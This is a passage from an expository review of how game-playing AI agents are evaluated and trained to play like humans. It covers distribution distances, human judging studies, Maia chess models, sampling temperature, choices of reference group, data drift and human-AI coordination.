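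The Wasserstein distance requires somebody to decide how far apart two actions are. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) numbers the actions and uses the difference between the numbers. It notes that the method makes most sense when actions have a natural order, as joystick angles do but attacking, healing and jumping don't. If every pair of different actions is treated as equally far apart, the Wasserstein distance is just a multiple of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|.

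The total variation distance is still useful for unordered choices. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses it to test a model of how people play games that are new to them. Participants watched videos of novices playing and predicted how likely various next moves were, and the researchers compared those predictions with the model's. This avoids the problem that a recording contains only one move for each position. But the comparison measures agreement with what people expect others to do (Bicchieri's empirical expectations), which may differ from what others actually do.

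### What the Counter-Strike distances missed

Durst and colleagues trained their bot on 123 hours of professional play. They compared it with a bot whose movement rules a skilled player had written over several months, and with the bot that comes with the game. In each round up to three defenders guard a bomb, and up to four attackers try to defuse it. The researchers ran 1,430 rounds five times with each bot controlling every character, and calculated earth mover's distances from the human rounds:

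| What the distance compares | Learned bot | Scripted bot | Game's own bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions on the map | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Positions when killing an enemy | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| Survival times | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The learned bot is closest to humans in three rows of the table, but the game's own bot is by far the closest on survival times. The players controlled by the game's bot live about as long as humans do, but they stand in different places and fight in the open. Someone who measured only survival times would have wrongly picked the game's bot as the most humanlike.

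Durst and colleagues think the learned bot survived too long because it had picked up a cautious strategy. That strategy appears in their training data, which came from a wider range of match situations, but not in the human rounds used for comparison. If they are right, part of the distance between the bot and the humans arises because the bot learned from a different kind of play.

The position maps also omit the order of events. Expert viewers noticed the learned bot going back to check areas it had already cleared, and jittering back and forth. A player who jitters on the spot for five seconds and one who stands guard there for as long look nearly the same on a map of where players spend their time.

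Distribution measures can also test how well a model has learned the game without testing whether it plays like a person. Microsoft's *Introducing Muse* presents a model trained on *Bleeding Edge* that generates both the game's video and the player's controller inputs. Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues (2025), in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, tested its consistency with the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares generated videos with real ones. They gave the model one second of a recorded match and the human's inputs for the next ten seconds, and it generated the video for those ten seconds. Because a person supplied the inputs, a small distance shows that the model has learned how the game responds to the controller, but not that it plays like a person. The researchers therefore assessed separately whether the model's own actions covered the full range of a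 human player's.

### Asking people to watch

Human judges can assess play without researchers choosing a quantity to measure in advance, but their judgements also reflect their own ideas about people and machines. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed 60 employees pairs of videos in which a character crossed a map to reach a goal. The game was made by Ninja Theory and appears to have been *Bleeding Edge*. Fighting was disabled and nobody else was on the map. The researchers had trained two agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of copying people. One agent received only coordinates and similar numbers, while the other also received a coarse image showing how far away things in front of it were.

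Each judge saw ten pairs, six of which included a human. In those six, judges picked the human 84 per cent of the time against the agent with the image and 77 per cent against the agent without it. Both agents reached their goals reliably, so skill alone did not make them look human.

The remaining four pairs compared the two agents with each other. Judges who had compared humans with the image agent chose that agent as the more human 78 per cent of the time. Judges who had compared humans with the other agent chose the image agent only 62 per cent of the time. Devlin and colleagues had matched the videos across the two groups, so they suspect that what people had already seen influenced their judgement. A score for human-likeness may therefore depend on which other videos are in the test.

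In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with paid online judges in the United States and added an agent of their own. The older agents swung the camera wildly, bumped into walls and moved too slowly, so the team penalised those faults in training and gave the new agent finer control over turning. Fifty people judged each older agent against a human, with a median accuracy of 83 per cent for both agents. For the new agent, 92 people had a median accuracy of 50 per cent, and the middle half of them scored between 33 and 67 per cent, as we would expect from people guessing on six pairs.

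The result is clear, but every judge of the new agent saw the same six pairs of videos, so we know more about how much judges vary than about how much the agent's behaviour does. The agent had also not learned from recordings of people. It passed because the researchers removed faults that viewers could see, and it may still have chosen routes that few people would take.

Milani and colleagues also analysed 395 of the reasons that judges gave. Judges mentioned smoothness of movement most often, and also talked about whether the character seemed to have a goal and responded to its surroundings. The more accurate judges tended to treat smooth movement as human, while the less accurate ones more often treated it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move more perfectly than a person. Familiarity with the game or with action games in general did not predict accuracy.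 The researchers expect familiarity to matter more for judging a full match than for judging walking, which everyone has seen.

The judges also disagreed about what "human" meant. The question asked which character moved more like a human would in the real world, and one judge objected that a certain jump would badly hurt a real person. Another thought that bumping into a wall looked human because players get distracted. In a sample of 53 answers, 11 were clearly about people playing a video game, 2 were clearly about people in the real world, and the other 40 could have been about either. An agent can't meet both standards if one requires avoiding dangerous drops and the other requires jumping off them as players do.

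Viewers can also have information that no player has. Durst and colleagues asked 15 people, ranging from complete novices to holders of the game's highest rank, to compare bird's-eye videos that showed players through walls. This view is good for judging teamwork, but a healer in a match never sees her team from above and may care more about whether the bot next to her reacts when she is hit.

### Asking people who are playing

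Open Lab's *User perceptions of player substitution with Deep Player Behavior Models* describes a four-week field study with 312 participants in *Korona:Nemesis*, an online fighting game released for the study. The researchers simulated a lost connection by replacing a human player with an agent trained to behave like that player. The remaining players couldn't tell the trained agents from the players they replaced, but they noticed substitutes that followed simpler hand-written rules.

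That contrast makes the result more convincing because it shows that the players were paying enough attention to notice a crude replacement. The study also took place over weeks of people's ordinary play. But strangers may fail to notice a substitute that a player's friends would quickly spot. Matching a player's level of performance is also easier than matching her habits.

It is hard to judge a bot while playing with or against it. Durst and colleagues had experts play with and against their bots, but the results were inconclusive because the players, by their own account, were too absorbed in the game to evaluate anyone's movement. When a player fails to detect a bot, the bot may behave like a person, or the player may have been too busy to notice. For some purposes the difference doesn't matter, since a studio may only need a bot that doesn't distract people.

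In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), 15 people played in teams of two against three AI teams in a game about holding a zone. In one AI team, a language model picked each character's skill (heading for the zone, fighting, holding the zone or retreating for health) about twice a second, and networks trained by reinforcement learning carried it out. Another team used a single network trained on the whole task, and the third followed hand-written rules. When asked which team felt most like competent human players, 9 people chose the team with the language model, 5 chose the one with the single network and 1 chose the one that followed rules.

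With so few people, this is good evidence only that the rule-based team seemed less human. Among the 14 who chose one of the other two teams, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would happen by chance about 42 per cent of the time. Hösch and colleagues report p = 0.027 for the difference between all three teams. A standard chi-square test on their counts gives about 0.04, but it too tests only whether people chose all three equally often.

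Participants may also have chosen a team because it was competent. The language-model team won 25.6 per cent of its rounds against people, compared with 13.3 per cent for the rule-based team and 1.1 per cent for the single-network team, and one participant who chose the language-model team gave its better play as a reason. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because the single-network team got five votes and the rule-based team got only one.

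The players gave different reasons from people watching videos. They talked about whether opponents adapted to them, varied their tactics and went for the objective, and said much less about smooth movement. Players also disagreed with each other about the same behaviour. One counted "random jumping" as human, while another said that jumping on the spot made the same team look like AI.

### Programs as judges

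Human judges are too slow to check every version of an agent, so Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers to do the same job. They used videos of four people and of their agents for training, and tested the classifiers on three other people and new runs of the agents. Accuracy ranged from 58 to 85 per cent. The two best classifiers received only the character's position over time, so they couldn't use the visual cues available to human judges.

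A classifier may rely on any difference between the recordings, including one that has nothing to do with play. For example, the human players had to stop their recordings by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end. The researchers cut those seconds out. Otherwise, a classifier could have identified the humans by that pause.

The classifiers also did badly at ranking the two agents by how human they looked, and some tended to reverse the order people gave. This is a serious weakness, because a developer mostly needs to know whether a new version looks more human than the last one. Devlin and colleagues advise against rewarding an agent for fooling such a classifier, since the agent may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes instead of becoming more like a person.

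A playstyle distance measures how differently two players act in the same circumstances. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) sorts game situations into a limited number of states and compares what two players do in each state that both of them visit:

d(A, B) = average over shared states s of W₂(π_A(· | s), π_B(· | s))

Here π_A(· | s) lists the probability that player A takes each action in state s, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares the distances before averaging them. For buttons, which have no natural order, the metric uses the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

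Comparing action probabilities in each state can reveal differences that attack counts miss. Suppose a player attacks wounded enemies with probability 0.9 and healthy ones with probability 0.1, while an agent does the reverse. If each meets five enemies of each kind, their attack counts have the same distribution, so the Wasserstein distance between the counts is zero. But in each state, one attacks with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so their probabilities of attacking and not attacking are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 apart.

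The comparison has to be between individual players. In the earlier example, half the people attacked with probability 0.9 and half with 0.1. If we pool everyone's actions, we get (0.5, 0.5), which is exactly what the agent does, so the distance is zero even though the agent is about 0.57 away from each person.

The result also depends on how a program divides the game into states. If the states are too fine, two players rarely share one. If they are too coarse, healthy and wounded enemies fall into the same state, which hides the difference between them. Because the formula uses only shared states, an agent that avoids every fight could seem very human based only on how it walks around. The choice of distance also matters. The 2021 metric uses W₂ because it is common and handles several linked controls at once, although the plain Wasserstein distance identified styles more accurately in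 one of the test games.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) extends this approach, tests it on identifying 200 Go players, and treats style as a reflection of a player's beliefs, values and intentions. The distance can't reveal those, since players may run equally often for different reasons.

### What changes with many players

Most of these measures describe players one at a time, so they can miss how teammates coordinate. Suppose two human teammates always approach from opposite sides, and each goes left half the time. Two bots that independently choose left or right with equal probability would match the humans perfectly when players are compared individually. But the bots would end up on the same side half the time, which the humans never do.

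To test what happens when a bot can't take other players into account, Durst and colleagues blocked the part of their network that relates players to one another. The distance from human play rose from 8.2 to 10.3 for map positions and from 6.7 to 8.2 for kill locations. But it barely changed for shots per kill (2.1 to 2.2) and fell slightly for survival times (4.9 to 4.6). Half of their distance measures therefore gave almost no sign that the bots were ignoring each other.

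Comparing the positions of all players at once is impractical because seven players on a map with 20 regions have 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, possible arrangements, most of which never occur in the recordings. Durst and colleagues instead counted 11 arrangements that experts recognise as teamwork, such as attackers coming from different directions. For these flanking moves, the learned bot's counts typically differed from the human counts by 27 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the scripted bot and 58 per cent for the game's own bot. This measure works well for known tactics, but it can't detect cooperation that nobody has defined.

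People also respond to the agent, which the frozen teammates in Sharma and colleagues' study couldn't do. The Counter-Strike bots responded to each other, but every player in a round was a copy of the same bot, so the distances don't show how it would play alongside people. If a bot holds its position because its copies do, human teammates might move on and leave it alone.

A better experiment would randomly assign one place in each match to either a person or the agent and compare what the other seven players do. If they stop healing the agent, or stop expecting help from it, the agent has changed the match even if its own statistics look human. Players don't have to judge anything in the middle of a fight, but the experiment needs many matches because the behaviour of seven people varies a lot for other reasons.

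The baseline for any score is how much groups of people differ from each other, which can be a lot when the groups are small. Suppose ten players attack with probability 0.9 and ten with probability 0.1, and we split them at random into two groups of ten. In about two splits out of three, one group gets at least six of the aggressive players. The two groups' expected attack counts are then at least 1.6 apart in Wasserstein distance, before we allow for chance variation in the fights. A distance of 2.8 between the agent and ten people is therefore weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks. With thousands of players in each group, the baseline would be close to zero and 2.8 would be a large gap.

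*Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* measures this variation directly by comparing every pair of human routes through a scenario and every pair of agent routes. This shows how much people's routes differ from each other, and whether the agents' routes vary more or less.

Human judgements need a baseline too. Durst and colleagues included recordings of real players among the videos that evaluators ranked, and those recordings ranked first. In the study by Hösch and colleagues, the team with the language model received the highest average rating for human-likeness, 2.8 out of 5. The researchers suggest that people may give low ratings when they know they are playing against AI. Without ratings for a human team under the same conditions, we can't tell whether 2.8 is poor or close to what a human team would have received.

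## Should the agent learn from all players or from a chosen group?

A developer who wants an agent to play like people can train it on every available recording. The agent may then play like none of the people recorded, although using all the recordings seems fair to everyone. How much its play differs from theirs depends partly on a setting unrelated to whose play it learned.

### Training on everyone

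Behaviour cloning produces a policy that gives every action a probability, and the agent then needs a rule for picking one. It usually draws an action at random, but the developer can first sharpen the probabilities with a setting called the sampling temperature. If p_i is the policy's probability for action i and τ is the temperature, the agent picks action i with probability

p_i^(1/τ) ÷ Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

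At temperature τ = 1, the agent uses the policy's probabilities unchanged. At lower temperatures it picks the most likely action more often, and near 0 it does so almost every time.

Suppose a situation has one right move and three wrong ones. The pooled players choose the right move half the time and split their errors evenly, so each wrong move has a probability of 1/6. At temperature 1, the agent is right 50 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares each probability, which gives 1/4 for the right move and 1/36 for each wrong one, so the agent is right 0.25 / (0.25 + 3/36) = 75 per cent of the time. At 0.25 it is right 96 per cent of the time, and near 0 it is almost always right. If every player in the pool gets this situation wrong half the time, an agent with a temperature below 1 plays it better than all of them, although its training never labelled any move as right.

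In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens over whole games of chess. They trained three networks on games from the online chess site Lichess, the first using only players rated up to 1000, the second players up to 1300 and the third players up to 1500. On Lichess, a lead of 200 rating points corresponds to winning about three games in four. The networks read each game as text and predicted the next character, without seeing a board or being given the rules. The researchers then rated each network over 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

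At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. They beat the best players in their training data only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues also proved that an agent cannot do this at temperature 1 if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any situation, because the agent then does only as well as the players do on average.

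Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In games by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different ways, so the pool's most common move is often better than any one player's.

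The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data had too little variety, and they found less variety in the moves of that pool than in those of the weaker pools. However, they could only check positions that came up more than 100 times, which are mostly openings and endgames. A simpler possible explanation is that a network of this size cannot play better than about 1500 without a board. The two successful networks both stopped at about that rating, although they were trained on very different players. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

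Low temperature makes play worse when people share a mistake. Suppose 40 per cent of players make a tempting but bad capture, 30 per cent find the right move, and the rest split evenly over three others. At temperature 0.5 the agent captures 57 per cent of the time, and near 0 it almost always captures. Chess players seem to share such habits. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes a known human bias towards captures and checks over quieter moves. It also compared the suggestions of Maia, a program trained on human games, with those of a strong engine, and found the same preference in Maia.

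Lowering the temperature makes an agent stronger but less like the people it is supposed to resemble. If players run from the corner eight times in ten, an agent at temperature 0.5 runs 94 per cent of the time, and one near 0 almost always runs. A studio that lowers the temperature to stop its bot from blundering will also make it less likely to copy the minority who stay with the healer, because the formula makes unusual choices rarer whether or not they are mistakes.

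Sampling at temperature 1 keeps the frequency of each choice right, but the agent can still mix different players' strategies. Suppose half the players rush a platform and then defend it, while the other half hang back and then attack from the side. If the agent doesn't remember its first decision and can't infer it from the screen, it will start one plan and finish the other in half its matches. Each choice is as common as it is among people, but nobody in the recordings combined them that way. One remedy is a longer memory, as we saw with the *Bleeding Edge* agent. Another is to train on players who are more alike.

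### Players of one skill level

Skill is the obvious way to group players, since most competitive games already rate them. A studio can't imitate beginners just by weakening a strong program until it loses as often as they do, because the program will still make different mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) limited how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish could look and tested how often each version chose the move a person had played. The versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of moves, and all of them, even the weakest, matched strong players better than weak ones.

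The researchers therefore trained nine networks called Maia, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million human games each. They tested each network on players from all the bands, leaving out opening moves and moves rushed at the end of the game.

| Maia network trained on | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| 1100s | 1200s | 50.8% |
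| 1300s | 1400s | 51.8% |
| 1500s | 1700s | 52.2% |
| 1700s | 1800s | 52.7% |
| 1900s | 1900s | 52.9% |

Each network predicts moves best for players near the rating band it learned from, and less well for players further away. The network trained on players rated in the 1900s predicted only 46 per cent of the moves of players in the 1100s. Changing the reference group from the 1100s to the 1900s changed the network's choice of move in 35 per cent of positions, which is a lot for a game in which many positions have one obvious reply.

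The nine separate networks can contradict each other. One may predict that players in its rating band will find the right move, while the next predicts that slightly better players will miss it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input, trained on 169 million games. On the older Maia test, it predicted 53.3 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 51.4 per cent for the best single Maia network. Its probability for the right move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 per cent of positions, compared with only about 1 per cent for the nine separate networks.

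Maia-2 also takes the opponent's rating into account. Changing the player's own rating altered up to 22 per cent of predicted moves, while changing the opponent's altered up to 6 per cent. We expect other players to matter much more in a team game, since a carrier who trusts her healer has options she otherwise lacks.

The most accurate of these models is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. It predicted 57.1 per cent of moves in a set of blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 51.6 per cent for the original networks. The researchers credit a network design that suits the geometry of the board, but Maia-3 differs from Maia-2 in two other ways. It uses the previous seven positions as well as the current one, and it learned from blitz games, like those in the test, instead of slower games.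 Part of the gap may therefore come from learning from a group that played the same kind of chess as the players in the test.

Imitating human players more accurately has so far made little difference to how willing people are to play an agent again. When Tang, Jiao and their co-authors randomly assigned Lichess players to face either Maia or the more accurate Maia-2, 41.2 per cent asked for a rematch after playing Maia-2 and 40.3 per cent after playing Maia.

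An agent trained on one skill band still needs a temperature setting. The original Maia networks output their most probable move, which amounts to a temperature near 0. If the errors of players rated in the 1100s are as varied as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest, a bot that always plays that band's most common move should be stronger than the people in it, and it will also repeat itself. A studio that wants the right strength and variety has to test for both by letting the agent play.

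Ratings also leave out much about how a person plays. A quick, reckless player and a slow, careful one may have the same rating. Ratings are even less informative in team games, where results depend partly on teammates.

### One particular player

For an agent that stands in for a disconnected player, the difficulty is getting enough recordings of her. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took a Maia network that already predicted players in general and continued its training on one person's games, repeating this for 400 people. They compared each personal model with the Maia network for that person's skill level:

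| Games by that player | Maia network for her level | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the general one, probably because it had memorised her games without picking up her habits. It needed about 5,000 games to outperform the general model. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours, and reports that fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played that many. Someone who plays for an hour a day would need nearly three years, and the model would then average how she played at the start with how she plays now.

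Their own system, Maia4All, needs only 20 games from a new player. It first adapts Maia-2 to a set of "prototype" players with long histories, about 2,500 games each according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026). A second network finds the prototype the new player most resembles, and training then adjusts that prototype's settings using her 20 games. Accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent, or about one more correctly predicted move in every 55.

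This approach needs less data from the player because it fills the gaps with data from someone similar. That is probably good enough for an agent that replaces her for two minutes, unless her regular squad knows her for a habit that her prototype doesn't have.

People do have such habits, at least in chess. McIlroy-Young, Wang and their co-authors tested all 400 personal models on 100 games by an unknown player and guessed that the player was the one whose model predicted the moves best. They were right 98 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent when they used only the player's serious mistakes. Accuracy fell to 55 per cent when they ignored roughly the first 15 moves by each side, so much of what identifies a player is in the opening.

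Mistakes are very personal, which fits the explanation for the results in *Transcendence*. Lowering the temperature removes errors that people don't share, and these are among the best clues to who is playing. An agent meant to stand in for a particular player therefore needs to keep her errors, even though her teammates might be happier without them.

The same result creates a privacy problem. The researchers removed usernames from their data, but a model that can recognise a player from her moves can also identify her when she plays on an anonymous account. They also point out that a rival could practise against a model of her before a match. Lichess games are public, so anyone can train such a model without asking her.

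An agent can imitate the same person it is fighting. In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) built a simplified version of a game from *Fire Emblem*, Nintendo's series of turn-based strategy games, in which two teams of four fight on a grid of 48 squares. Each participant first played against enemies that followed fixed rules. In Mirror Mode, they then fought enemies trained on recordings of their own play, using both imitation and rewards. The trained enemies copied people's defensive play well but not their attacks. Participants recognised their own ways of retreating and were more satisfied with Mirror Mode than with the ordinary game.

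The satisfaction result is hard to attribute to imitation. The ordinary enemies predictably attacked whatever came into range, so players may have welcomed any enemy that behaved differently. Mirror Mode also used a different map and gave the enemy the same units as the player. A better comparison would include enemies trained on a stranger's recordings. The program replaces an impossible attack with one on a randomly chosen square in range, which may explain the weak imitation of attacks.

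### A style without recordings

Developers can also describe how an agent should play and train it to fit the description. Cilan and Özgövde (2026) do this in *UBCL*, using a game they made for the purpose, in which two teams of two collect objects and fight. They describe a playing style with six numbers between 0 and 1, which cover traits such as aggressiveness, cooperation, mobility and willingness to take risks. Every agent gets six random target numbers at the start of each training match. During the match, the agent receives its targets and its current numbers, and earns a reward whenever the distance between them shrinks.

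For example, an agent with an aggressiveness of 0.5 and a target of 0.8 is 0.3 away from its target style if its other values already match. If it attacks somebody and its aggressiveness rises to 0.6, the distance falls to 0.2 and it earns a reward. If it keeps attacking until its aggressiveness passes 0.8, the distance grows again and it loses reward. In this way, one policy learns to produce every style without human recordings.

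To imitate a particular person, a developer calculates her six numbers, possibly from a single match, and sets them as the agent's target. This takes far less data than Maia4All, which needs 20 of the person's games plus thousands from other people. The method produced much more varied play than training agents only to win. It matched scoring targets most closely and did less well on mobility and cooperation, which is important in a team game.

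Cilan and Özgövde's method can also imitate only the parts of a style that its six numbers describe, which leaves out most of how a person plays. For example, an agent could reach the right number for aggressiveness by attacking at moments no human would choose.

It also leaves open whose style to use. Choosing targets at random covers the whole range evenly, which is useful in training because the agent learns what its actions do, but human players aren't spread evenly across that range. If they occupied 60 per cent of the range on each of the six traits, independently, fewer than 5 per cent of random targets would fall within human limits on all six (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). A studio that filled its matches with random styles would get a varied population, but most of the agents would play unlike any human. To get a humanlike population, the studio has to measure how human players are distributed,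 so it still has to choose which players to measure.

### Experts

Recordings of experts contain fewer mistakes, so an agent can learn sound play from them without needing a low sampling temperature to reduce errors. Data from different experts may also be slightly easier to pool. In the Maia results, prediction accuracy rises a little with player rating, which suggests that stronger players make more similar choices. Experts are a sensible reference group if the agent is meant to be a challenging opponent or to show learners how good players move.

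However, professionals' behaviour is suited to playing with other professionals. In the earlier example of two teammates in a losing fight, staying is worthwhile only if the teammate will probably stay too. If professionals usually stay and beginners usually run, an agent that learned to stay from professionals would also stay when its teammate was a beginner, and would lose the fight alone.

Experts are also hard to imitate. McIlroy-Young, Wang and their co-authors tried to build personal models of grandmasters and did not get the same gains as for ordinary players. Carlson (2026) offers an explanation in *Matilda*, concluding that the best players' moves depend on calculation that a network trained only to recognise typical moves cannot reproduce. His system takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely for a human, has Stockfish evaluate each one, and uses the evaluations to adjust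 Maia-3's probabilities. This raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent for blitz players rated above 3000 but made almost no difference for players below 2800.

This is one researcher's preprint, and its group of players above 3000 contains only 105 people, but predictions improved for 91 per cent of them. A studio that wants to copy experts may therefore need a planning system as well as recordings.

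Experts are a small minority of the people who will encounter the agent. On Lichess in 2020, only about 10 per cent of players had a rating above 2000. The other 90 per cent may not understand the plans of a bot teammate trained on professionals, and a studio that called the bot "human-like" would be describing its resemblance to only a small share of players.

### Who gets into the recordings

Learning from "all players" normally means learning from everyone in the recordings, where people appear in proportion to how much they play. If 100 of a game's 1,000 players play 50 matches a month and the other 900 play 5, the regulars are 10 per cent of the players but supply 5,000 of the 9,500 records, or 53 per cent. An agent trained on all the records would therefore learn slightly more from the regulars than from the other 900 players combined.

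Whether this is a bias depends on what the agent is for. Regulars also fill 53 per cent of the places in matches, so an agent trained on unweighted records resembles the people a player meets. If the agent should represent the game's players, each person should count equally, which the developer can achieve by weighting each record by one divided by the number of matches that person played. Monroe and colleagues made a third choice and re-sampled their games so that every skill level counted equally, because most games come from the middle of the range. Their training data therefore gives more weight to very weak and very strong players than a random sample of games would.

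Weighting can't make up for players who are missing from the data. McIlroy-Young, Wang and their co-authors built personal models only for players with an account more than a year old, a recent game and a fairly stable rating. These conditions exclude newcomers, players who have quit, and anyone who is improving fast.

A rating or label may also mean different things on different platforms. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that online chess ratings run well above those of the US Chess Federation, so a network that matches players rated 1500 on Lichess would play worse than federation players with the same rating. In a shooter, people using controllers and people using a mouse may aim and turn so differently that a mixture of their behaviour resembles neither group.

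Region probably matters too. Cilan and Özgövde cite research showing that players' habits vary a lot with cultural background, but a studio would still need to measure how large the differences are in its own game. It could adapt the Maia experiment by training one policy on each region's players and testing it on players from all the others. If a policy trained on Korean players predicts Brazilian players as well as the Brazilian policy does, pooling the two groups does little harm. The players compared would need similar skill and connection speeds, since players with slow connections see enemies late and may run sooner whatever their region.

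When recording requires consent, the players who agree may differ from those who refuse. Players who are embarrassed by their play may refuse, and so may people who play with their children in the room. A studio should respect refusals, but it shouldn't assume that the volunteers represent everyone else.

Clips that players choose to upload would distort an agent much more. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters at the corner, players run 800 times and stay 200 times, and that staying succeeds only 20 times. They upload half of the successful stands, because these are exciting, and 1 per cent of everything else. The uploads then include about 8 clips of running, 10 of successful stands and 2 of failed ones. In the clips, players stay 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, and staying works about 85 per cent of the time instead of 10. An agent trained on them would be visibly reckless in every match.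 These numbers are invented, but any selection of clips for excitement would bias the agent in this direction. The developer could use the clips to teach the agent how to aim or move, and train its decisions on complete matches.

### When the players change

The data on a reference group also comes from a particular period. The rules of chess have not changed over the period these datasets cover, and individual habits seem stable at least over short periods. McIlroy-Young, Wang and their co-authors tested their personal models on games played after the training data ended, all within one month, and got much the same results as on earlier games.

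Online games change more because studios release patches, updates that can alter how strong a character is or how long healing takes. Suppose players used to run from the corner 80 per cent of the time, and a patch that strengthens healers cuts this to 40 per cent. If the training data contains nine old matches for every new one, an agent that matches this data will run 76 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as players do after the patch.

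Discarding everything from before the patch would fix this but leave very little data, and in the first weeks people are still working out what the patch has done. It is often better to keep the old matches and give the network each match's game version as an input, just as Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as input. The network can then use all the matches to learn how people aim and move, and use the recent ones to learn when they now run. Carlson mentions a similar network for the board game Go, which predicts human moves for a given strength and era.

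People also change because they learn from machines. Any Lichess player can ask for a computer analysis of a game, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report that about 10 per cent of games have one. Some of the human moves in the Maia data therefore come from people who had studied what Stockfish would have played. People still chose and understood these moves, but the moves are evidence of how people play in a world with strong engines.

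Some of the players in game records are machines. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules, which can include cheating with an engine. These accounts had supplied between 76 and 98 per cent of his data for ratings above 3000, and between 12 and 42 per cent for the 2800s, but they were rare among club players. This is compatible with McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's claim that the Lichess records consist almost entirely of genuine human games at the ratings they studied. But a developer who wanted to learn from the best human players, and trained on every account rated above 3000, would have trained mostly on bots and flagged accounts.

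A studio knows which places its own agents filled, so it can leave them out of the next training set. If it keeps them in, any harm depends on how the agents play. Suppose people run from the corner 80 per cent of the time and agents fill a fifth of the places. Agents at temperature 1 also run 80 per cent of the time, so adding their matches doesn't change the rate. Agents at temperature 0.5 run 94 per cent of the time, which raises the rate in the combined records to 83 per cent. An agent trained on those records and sampled at temperature 0.5 will run 96 per cent of the time. If people keep playing the same way, further rounds of training barely change either rate.

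The share of players who run keeps rising if people adapt to what they see. Suppose that after each new version of the agent, human players come to run as often as the average participant, human or agent, in their recent matches. The studio retrains the agent each time at temperature 0.5, using only records of human play. The share of people who run still rises from 80 per cent to 83, then 85, and reaches 93 per cent after six rounds. Each agent exaggerates the habits of the current players, who then move towards the agent, until eventually nobody stays with the healer.

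Real players wouldn't copy their surroundings so mechanically, and some would stubbornly stay. But the example does show that comparing an agent with current players can't reveal this kind of change. After six rounds the agent runs more than 99 per cent of the time and people run 93 per cent of the time. The gap has narrowed from 14 percentage points at the start to about 6, so by that measure alignment has improved.

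The studio could keep using the players from before the agent arrived as its reference group. That group stays fixed, but it becomes less relevant with every patch, and the studio would be treating anything people have learned since as an error. A better approach is to keep some matches free of agents and compare people there with people elsewhere under the same patch. Players who move between the two would carry their habits with them, so the studio would need to keep agents away from a whole region, or from a group of players who meet only each other.

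Those matches would show how people play now without the agent's influence, so the people in them are the most defensible reference group for an agent meant to resemble human players. The matches would not show that the change elsewhere was bad, since players there may have learned from the agents that saving the cells wins more matches and be glad to know it.

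## When does matching human conventions make an agent a better partner?

A studio may not mind whether its AI player plays like a human, as long as it helps its team. But the agent still needs some information about how people play, because a move that relies on a teammate works only if the teammate does their part.

### Strong with copies, weak with people

AI programs have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess through self-play, in which they learn by playing against copies of themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works in competition but can fail in cooperation. A surprising move usually helps the agent when an opponent makes it, but can ruin the agent's plan when a partner does. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two branches of a game. Against an opponent, it picks the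 branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. With a partner, it picks the branch where good play by both would earn 8, but they get 1 if the partner does something else.

An agent can coordinate badly with a human partner who makes no mistakes. Two cooks who share a ring-shaped corridor can avoid blocking each other if both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. Two copies of an agent trained together will settle on one of these conventions, but nothing in their training favours the one that people use.

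In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They work together to build five piles in order, for up to 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a code that works well but that no person would guess.

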